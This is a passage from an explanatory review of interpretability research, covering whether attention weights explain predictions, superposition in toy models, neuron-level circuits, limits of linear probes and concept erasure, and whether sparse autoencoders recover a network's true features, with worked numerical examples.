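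Wiegreffe and Pinter did not find this surprising, since a two-class prediction is a single number and the average film review in the data had 179 tokens. By the same counting as above, fixing that number and keeping the sum of the weights at 1 leaves 177 dimensions in which the weights can move. They objected that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network frozen, so no actual model produced these weights.

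They therefore trained complete models to match the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This worked, though the differences were smaller than in the text-by-text search. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, where the maximum possible difference is about 0.693.

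To find out whether ordinary attention weights carry useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They compared F1 scores for several sets of weights:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Weights the simpler network learned itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
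| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Weights from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on both datasets. On a second medical dataset, about anaemia, the alternative weights were just as useful. On two sets of news articles, a model with fixed, equal weights was nearly as accurate as one with learned attention, so there was little that attention could explain.

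Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed Jain and Wallace's claim that attention does not provide a unique faithful explanation, using models that actually produce different weights. The stronger claim that learned weights are arbitrary did not hold up. The weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but a large weight on a word doesn't show that the model made its prediction because of that word.

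Testing whether attention weights explain a prediction requires an intervention. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to pick out sentences in legal cases, then removes the highest-weighted sentences and checks whether the predictions change.

### A bracket-matching task

Nobody knew what algorithm the classifiers in this dispute were supposed to have learned. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a task based on bounded Dyck languages, which has a well-understood solution. A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A bounded Dyck language also limits the depth, which is the number of brackets open at any point.

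A conventional program solves the task with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears, so the top bracket determines which closing bracket may come next. One might expect an attention head to put most of its weight on this last unmatched bracket, and earlier researchers had seen such "stack-like" patterns in trained transformers.

Wen and colleagues call a method myopic if it examines single components, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix, without considering how they work together. Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. A matched pair of brackets should not affect later predictions, so the two brackets' contributions to the second attention layer, each an attention weight times a value vector, must cancel.

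The proof repeatedly inserts the same matched pair into a string. If the pair contributes a vector s and the rest of the string contributes v, then β insertions give v + βs. The network rescales this vector to a fixed length, so when β is large, the result points mostly in the direction of s.

For example, two strings that need different closing brackets might have v = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), with s = (1, 1) for both. After 100 insertions, the rescaled vectors are about (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711). More insertions bring them closer, until the later steps can't separate them. The network can be correct on strings of every length only if s is zero.

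This requirement leads to what Wen and colleagues call the balance condition. The gap between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket supplies the query. The condition restricts these gaps but still allows a wide range of attention patterns, including equal weight on every token.

A transformer can track brackets with equal attention weights. For example, if "(" has the value vector a, "[" has b, and "]" has −b, then the average over the string "([]" is a multiple of a. This shows that the last unmatched bracket is "(", so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be ")". Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate Dyck strings of any length. Its attention pattern contains no information about the brackets, because the information needed for the task is in the values.

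A further theorem covers single weight matrices in a large transformer with random weights. For any one of these matrices and any two smaller transformers of a given size, it is very likely that weights can be deleted from the large transformer in two ways, so that each version approximates one of the smaller transformers and both contain the same chosen matrix. This is possible because the large transformer has spare layers that only pass their input along, and the chosen matrix can belong to one of them. Inspecting that matrix alone therefore can't show which function the pruned network computes.

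These theorems concern which networks exist, and training might still favour stack-like patterns, so Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on similar strings, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. Across models trained from 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 expected for purely random patterns.

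The patterns varied much less in the setting closest to the theorem, where Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth. The average difference fell to 0.24, though changing the learning rate or the encoding of type and depth still produced different patterns. The theorem shows that many patterns can solve the task, but how many of them training produces depends on the architecture and the training set-up.

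The ordinary models had not fully learned to match brackets either, since they did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Models that violated the balance condition more did worse on these long strings. Violations fell and accuracy improved when training penalised models for changing their prediction after matched brackets were added to the front of a string. The size of the violation depends on attention scores and value vectors together, and it gave information about behaviour that the attention pattern alone did not.

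### More features than neurons

Early research on single neurons in artificial networks followed the "Neuron Doctrine" of neuroscience, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as the idea that individual neurons are the nervous system's structural and functional units. In an ideal image classifier, each neuron would respond to only one feature, such as the color red or a dog snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the models they have studied are like this, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

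It may be impossible to give every feature its own neuron, because a layer may represent more features than it has neurons. If a layer with 1,000 neurons represents 1,001 features, at least one feature has no neuron of its own. No training method or better search for neurons can change this.

The argument depends on the premise that networks represent more features than they have neurons. This is hard to verify, partly because researchers don't agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

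*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that a small network can store more features than it has neurons. The network is trained to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx and then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The features are sparse, meaning that each is zero most of the time.

How the model stores five features in two hidden dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When all are usually active, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and does not store the rest. When each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon, with neighboring directions 72 degrees apart.

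| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 responds to all five features. If its activation is 0.31, feature B or feature E may be fully active, or feature A may be active at about a third of full strength.

The model can still recover a single active feature from both neurons together. If only A is active, with strength 1, projecting the hidden vector onto the five directions gives 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A bias of −0.31 lowers A to 0.69 and B and E to zero, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only A remains. Longer direction vectors can make up for the loss of strength.

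The scheme fails when several features are active. A and C together give the hidden vector (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly in the direction of B, so the model recovers B alone, although B is inactive. Sparsity reduces these errors by making features less likely to be active together. If each of the five features is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only about 8% of inputs.

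Training balances the benefit of storing another feature against the interference it causes. In a purely linear version of the model, the interference always outweighs the benefit, so the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. ReLU changes the balance because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active, so that interference adds nothing to the loss.

A layer with m dimensions has room for at most m perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with m. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model with equally important features, identifies an intermediate case in which directions overlap but the model still leaves some features out.

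Elhage and colleagues show that superposition occurs in small networks trained on artificial data, but they say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does carry over, we should expect a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things.

### When coordinates matter

The two "neurons" of the pentagon have a further problem, which would remain even without superposition. Rotating the whole pentagon can change which features a neuron responds to, but it leaves the toy model's output unchanged. If R is a rotation, replacing W with RW gives (RW)ᵀRW = WᵀW, and the output depends on W only through this product. For example, after a rotation by 18 degrees, feature B lies at 90 degrees and neuron 1 no longer responds to it.

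The same is true wherever a network uses activations only through linear maps. We can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix, provided that we multiply by its inverse before the next weights. Every output stays the same, but each coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis, and give word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer as examples. What a single coordinate means there depends on an arbitrary choice of basis.

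A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The hidden neurons of an MLP therefore do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity applies to each neuron separately.

This makes it reasonable to ask what an MLP neuron does, but the answer may not be simple. The architecture favors features that align with individual neurons, while superposition works against that alignment. Which effect is stronger in trained language models is an empirical question.

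### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. But these comparisons used the outputs of MLP layers, which mix the hidden neurons' activations into residual-stream coordinates. Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons' activations before this mixing.

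They tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, for example on whether it continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also replaced the circuit itself to see whether the preference disappeared.

Using hidden neurons instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When Arora and colleagues chose the neurons with Integrated Gradients, the circuits still fell short of those built from sparse autoencoders. They closed this gap by switching to RelP, which calculates gradients after freezing the model's nonlinear steps at their current values. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The tests intervene on the original model, so they don't rely on the attribution scores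 being correct.

A case study on the related chat model used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

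These results show that neurons can be useful parts of a circuit. They also undermine the argument that researchers need learned dictionaries to find small circuits, at least for the tasks and dictionaries tested. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas a dictionary only approximately reconstructs the model's activations.

The counting argument still holds, however, because a small circuit identifies the neurons that matter for one task, not everything those neurons do. In the pentagon, neuron 1 gives the strength of A exactly if we test only inputs on which A is the sole active feature, but it responds to four other features on other inputs. Testing a language model only on sentences built from a few templates restricts its inputs in a similar way.

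A small circuit may still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% on the measure of preserved behaviour.

Another response is to change the network so that its neurons are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For several hand-made tasks, removing the parts a task didn't need left circuits whose neurons often matched natural concepts. The sparsity made the models less capable, and the findings concern only these specially trained models.

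The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results on these circuits but also presents four lines of evidence that the pruning method finds circuits that don't match what the model does. Its author warns against judging circuits only by size and task performance, because a circuit can do well on both and still misrepresent the model.

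## Are linear directions enough to describe what a network represents?

In the pentagon, each feature has its own direction even though neither neuron represents only one feature. According to the linear representation hypothesis, trained networks also represent concepts as directions in activation space.

Researchers use the name for at least three different claims about a concept and a layer's activation vector h:

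- A linear readout can detect the concept. There is an affine function w · h + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, whose value shows whether the concept is present. Researchers look for one by training a linear probe, which is a classifier of this form.
- Adding a multiple of a fixed vector to h changes the concept in the model's later computation. Researchers call this steering.
- The concept occupies one dimension, so the position of h along a single line contains everything the network represents about it.

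A concept can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation on ordinary inputs, but the rest of the network uses only one of them. A probe can read the concept from the unused neuron, yet changing that neuron has no effect on the output.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) distinguish a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong form, in which they encode all concepts linearly. They accept that there is ample evidence for linear encoding, but a single counterexample would refute the strong form.

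### When does a linear probe have nothing to find?

A probe may fail because it had too little data, or because the concept is not linearly readable. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove exactly when a concept is linearly unreadable. If every class has the same mean activation, no affine predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. The converse also holds. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the predictions' losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are convex.

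For two classes, the proof works as follows:

1. Take any affine predictor. By convexity, its average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class.
2. Because the predictor is affine, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's mean activation.
3. If the classes have the same mean, this prediction is the same for both. A constant predictor that always gives this value therefore does at least as well.
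4. For the converse, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which is the share p of examples in class 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights w is then p(1 − p)(μ0 − μ1), where μ0 and μ1 are the class means. If the means differ, a small step from w = 0 towards μ1 − μ0 lowers the loss.

The theorem is an obstruction for affine predictors only. Consider four equally likely activations, two in each class:

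| Activation (h1, h2) | Class | s = h1 + h2 | ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both class means are (0, 0), so the theorem applies. A constant guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 at every point. The affine predictor 0.5 + s/4 is right at (1, 1) but wrong by 1 at (−1, −1), and its average squared error is higher, at 0.375. A linear probe can't find the class at this layer, but two ReLU neurons in the next layer can compute |h1 + h2|, shown in the last column, which separates the classes perfectly.

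The theorem doesn't cover every measure of success. The rule "class 1 if s is greater than 1" classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant guess gets two. Accuracy isn't a convex loss, because every wrong answer counts the same however far its score is from the threshold, so step 1 of the proof fails. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ranking measures. For example, if one class has the scores 1, 1 and −2 and the second has 0, 0 and 0, both means are zero, but a random member of the first class outranks a random member of the second two times out of three.

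Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to erase concepts. Their method, LEACE, makes the class means equal using the affine transformation that changes the representations least, measured by average squared change. LEACE changes nothing in the four-point example because the means are already equal, so the next layer can still compute the class. They also propose erasing the concept at every layer, which in this example would erase the class once the ReLU neurons have made it linearly readable.

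Even when the overall means are equal, they may differ within subgroups. He, Li and colleagues consider a hospital that wants to share representations of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing which patients have a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. Suppose also that a linear probe can't detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, so the mean activation is a for patients with a collapsed lung and b for the rest, whether or not they have a tube. The mean is then 0.8a + 0.2b for all patients with a tube and 0.2a + 0.8b for all those without. These are equal only if a = b, in which case a linear probe can't detect the diagnosis either.

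If an eraser equalises the overall means but preserves a linear signal for the diagnosis, the tube must therefore remain linearly readable within at least one diagnosis group. He, Li and colleagues prove this for any two associated binary labels. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, they found this leakage after LEACE in all four image models. Whether a concept is linearly readable depends on which inputs are considered as well as on the layer.

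### Circles for days and months

Some concepts can be read out linearly but need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months in the same way.

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, with Monday at 0° and each later day 51.4° further round. The points form a regular heptagon, so a straight line can separate any day from the other six, and a linear probe can detect it. But a single dimension can't represent the weekly cycle, since numbering the days from 1 to 7 puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

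A fixed steering vector also cannot represent "one day later", because moving every day forward by one requires a rotation. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday's position, (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is at an angle of 136°. The result should be at Friday's angle, 206°, but it falls between Wednesday (103°) and Thursday (154°).

Two coordinates, such as latitude and longitude, may be two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however we rotate the axes.

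To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

In the two larger models, they found the plane containing the circle at the day or month token. They moved the activation to the position of a different day or month in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's entire activation at that token. In Mistral, they also tried other positions in the plane, and the results suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

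These interventions show that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they find the answer by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the later steps in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues' main evidence comes from moving the part of the activation that holds the result into a prompt of the form "a + b =". The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and it never named a month. When the original prompt's answer was March, the model gave different numbers depending on whether the sum was 3 or 15. The addition takes place at layer 18, but they could not reliably detect a circle of months at the final token before layers 22 to 25. The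 model represents the sum with circles whose periods suit decimal numbers (2, 5 and 10, for example) rather than the 12 months.

Finding a circle therefore reveals little about the algorithm. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to a symmetry in text. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. The paper proves that this symmetry governs the geometry in word embedding models, which may explain why GPT-2 has circles that it can't use for calendar arithmetic.

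It is also unclear whether the positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moves a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). Clock times shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

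They also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway along the circle to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. In this model, time of day has an ordinary steering direction, while the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states.

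### Are subspaces enough?

A common defence of the hypothesis drops the requirement that features be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane, which is a low-dimensional linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues likewise define the hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Without a limit on the dimension of these subspaces, however, the claim would be true of every network, because the whole activation space is also a linear subspace.

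This defence covers the circles but not the codes that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which store a sequence in a single state vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks represented a token's position by the token's magnitude in the state vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

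We can build such a code in one dimension. Let token a be +1 and token b be −1, multiply the values at the three positions of a sequence by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and add the results. The sequence a, b, a becomes 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. We have to decode the tokens in order, subtracting each one's contribution before reading the next. The sum is positive, so the first token is a. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.25, so the second token is b. Subtracting −0.5 leaves 0.25, so the third token is a.

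No linear readout can reliably recover the third token. The eight possible sequences have values from −1.75 to 1.75 in steps of 0.5, and the third token alternates between b and a as the value increases, so the best threshold classifies only five of the eight correctly. The third token also has no separate subspace, because all three tokens share the only dimension.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by trying to change chosen tokens in the state vector and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The networks had 48 to 1,024 dimensions, and all solved the original task with at least 95% accuracy.

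| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Replace subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change a token at its position's scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The search for subspaces failed in the small networks, but the same method succeeded in equally small networks trained without feeding each output token back in as input, which is the step that peels off a token. This suggests that the failure wasn't due to a weak search method. In the 64-dimensional onion networks, linear probes and small neural networks for predicting the whole sequence at once also failed, while a probe that removed tokens one by one had 98% accuracy. These experiments on particular trained networks don't prove that no suitable subspaces exist.

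In the largest networks, both the subspace intervention and the onion intervention work, so a successful onion intervention doesn't by itself show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one also depends on the linear interventions failing in those networks.

Onion codes fail the subspace test but still allow a kind of steering. In the one-dimensional example, adding 0.5 changes the third token from b to a, whatever the other tokens are. Csordás and colleagues similarly intervene by adding a fixed vector for each position and each pair of old and new tokens. However, the length of a vector does not measure how strongly a concept is present, because halving the contribution of an a in the first position turns it into that of an a in the second.

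This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, although it is unclear how often such codes occur elsewhere. Csordás and colleagues found that only the smallest networks depended on them, and the codes suit sequences that a network reads back in a fixed order. The researchers suspect that language models could develop similar codes, because these models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, but they didn't test this. Allowing any nonlinear description would be too permissive, since descriptions with unrestricted alignment maps are vacuous. The onion description is much narrower, with one vector per token and a simple formula for how the vector's scale depends on position.

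### Linear probes and new combinations

Superposition can make a linear probe fail even when every feature has its own direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which activations are linear mixtures of concepts, from linear accessibility, in which a linear map can recover the concepts.

Suppose each feature in the pentagon is either fully on or off, and at most two are on at once. The 16 possible combinations give 16 different hidden vectors, so a nonlinear decoder can always recover which features are on. But the vector for A and C together is shorter than B's and points in the same direction, so it lies on the line between (0, 0), where no feature is on, and (0.31, 0.95), where only B is on. A linear probe that correctly classifies A as off at both ends of this line must also classify it as off in between,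 including at the point where A and C are both on. So no linear probe for A can be right for all 16 combinations.

The probe can still classify every training example correctly. Suppose the training data never include A together with C or D. Neuron 1's activation is then at least 1 whenever A is on and at most 0.62 whenever A is off, so a threshold of 0.8 separates the two cases. When A does occur with C or D, the activation is 0.19, so the probe misses A every time. This is a failure of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts.

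Adding dimensions would help a linear readout, but it needs many more than a nonlinear method does. If k out of n concepts are active at once, nonlinear methods can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a lower bound for linear recovery that grows roughly with k². For a million concepts with 100 active, they calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions. Both calculated figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

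Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and withheld certain combinations of them from training. They compared a linear probe with sparse coding, which searches for a small set of active directions separately for each input. With up to 500 concepts, a classifier using the sparse codes had 92% accuracy on new combinations, against 83% for the linear probe. With many more concepts, sparse coding fell behind the probe because it no longer learned the right directions. When the researchers supplied the true directions, its accuracy was about 97%.

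The difference almost disappears on activations from a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. Across eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6%. These tests didn't withhold any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural language that does. It is therefore unknown how often linear probes on language models fail in this way.

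## Do sparse dictionaries recover the features a network uses?

When a network stores more features than it has neurons, single neurons and linear probes may both fail to separate them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work out the features' directions from the activations, without a predefined list of concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how this work began with small transformers, where SAEs found directions for DNA sequences and legal terms, and later expanded to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the directions are easy to label, but it is much harder to show that the network uses them and that they are not just one of many possible ways to decompose its activations.

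### How an SAE works

An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z is the code. Its entries, called latents, usually outnumber the entries of x many times over. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions in the amounts the code gives. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

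‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the code's entries, weighted by λ. The dictionary directions usually have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the code's entries.

Some newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK makes the same selection over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Researchers usually report reconstruction accuracy as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

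A sparse autoencoder's loss does not depend on what the network does with the activation x afterwards. The autoencoder can therefore find the network's features only if accurate reconstruction and sparsity are enough to identify them.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Suppose that every activation really is a combination of at most K out of M directions. Even someone who knows the directions may not be able to tell which of them are active. In the pentagon, features A and C at full strength give the same vector as B at strength 0.62. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, exclude such cases with a condition on the matrix A of directions. For some fixed γ above zero, every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries must satisfy

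‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖.

Two codes with at most K active entries each differ in at most 2K places. If they gave the same activation, their difference v would satisfy Av = 0. By the condition, v would then be zero, so the codes would be the same. The pentagon meets the condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2.

Finding the directions also requires varied data. Peng and colleagues call the features rich if, for every set of K features, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the codes that use only that set. Roughly, every combination of K features has to occur, with strengths that vary freely.

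Earlier theorems established that, under conditions of this kind, only one dictionary has size M and uses at most K directions per input. Peng and colleagues also consider dictionaries of other sizes. They prove that no dictionary that meets the geometric condition can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active directions, and that any such dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active directions for some input. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person needs two words, "sidewalktree" and another meaning "without the sidewalk", instead of just "tree".

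The theorem assumes that such features exist, and Peng and colleagues note that it doesn't prove they do. It also doesn't apply when one feature, A, never appears without another, B. Take any set of K features that contains A but not B. A is inactive in every input that uses only features from this set, so the codes for these inputs all lie in the smaller subspace where A is zero, and the features are not rich. This excludes features that always occur together, as well as hierarchies, since "labrador" never applies to anything that isn't a dog.

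### Two features that always appear together

Suppose that a network represents two features by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that on every input they have the same strength. All activations then have the form (a, a). Here are three dictionaries for them:

| Directions in the dictionary | Code for (3, 3) | Reconstruction error | Sum of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 3 | 0 | 6 |
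| (0.71, 0.71) | 4.24 | 0 | 4.24 |
| (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 and 2.24 | 0 | 4.47 |

All three reconstruct every activation perfectly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish the true pair from the others. The sparsity penalty favours the merged direction. More data of the same kind would not help.

The problem remains even if the strengths vary a little. If one feature can be up to twice as strong as the other, a single direction can no longer reconstruct everything, but the third dictionary still can, and its code is always smaller than the true dictionary's.

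Whether merging the features is harmful depends on how the next layer uses them. If that layer computes h1 − 2h2, where h1 and h2 are the two features' strengths, the activation (3, 3) gives −3, and switching off only the second feature gives 3. The merged dictionary can't describe this intervention because it has no separate entry for the second feature.

### How the sparsity penalty shapes the dictionary

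The merged direction has a lower penalty because of the triangle inequality. If x is a sum of unit vectors with positive coefficients, the coefficients sum to at least the length of x, with equality only when every vector points the same way as x. Ignoring the bias, the code with the lowest penalty for any single activation is therefore one latent that points in the same direction as the activation.

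A small dictionary has to share its directions among many inputs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that when width is unlimited, an optimal dictionary can instead give each data point its own direction. Points on the same ray from the bias can share a direction, and points close to the bias need none. Larger dictionaries can therefore keep splitting concepts into finer ones, whether or not the network divides them that finely.

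Dorrell's central result is a condition that holds for any dictionary that no small change can improve. It relates the angle between two latents' directions to the values one latent takes while the other is off. It implies that no latent in such a dictionary turns on only while another is on, unless the two have the same direction.

For example, suppose every poodle has the activation (1, 0) and every labrador has (1, 1). The natural dictionary contains "dog", (1, 0), and "labrador", (0, 1), and its latent activations sum to 1 for a poodle and 2 for a labrador. Replacing (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71) keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the labrador's sum to 1.41, but the "dog" latent no longer activates on labradors.

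Researchers call this feature absorption and have seen it in real SAEs, where a latent for words starting with S may fail to respond to "short". In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent such as "maths" with narrower ones such as "geometry" and "topology". Since the objective alone produces both effects, neither is evidence that the network lacks the broad concept.

Another oddity, with a similar explanation, is that SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 contain pairs of latents that point in opposite directions and are often active. For data that vary along a single line, Dorrell proves that an optimal SAE needs at most two latents. When λ is small, the optimal SAE uses an opposite pair if the variable is active more than half the time and a single latent otherwise.

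These theorems describe ideal solutions to the original loss and don't specifically address TopK or other designs. Their conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. Dorrell checked the conditions on an existing SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data, but he did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code. A dictionary that is close to optimal for its training data can therefore be a poor fit for other inputs to the same network.

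Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They prove that a dictionary with too few directions can still approximately recover the most common true features, and that it recovers more of them as it grows. With an adjustment, this also holds for hierarchies, so large enough dictionaries should contain both "dog" and "labrador". The two theories optimise different things. Peng and colleagues fix the maximum number of active latents and don't penalise the sum of the code. They also consider only dictionaries that meet the geometric condition, which rules out separate directions for "dog", "labrador" and their sum when K is 2 or more. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce that condition.

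### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation combined about 20 of them with varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

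In the simpler setting, each of the 3,200 features was active on 0.625% of inputs. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka (which arranges latents in a hierarchy) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK found only 3.

In the more realistic setting, some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on only one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs each recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

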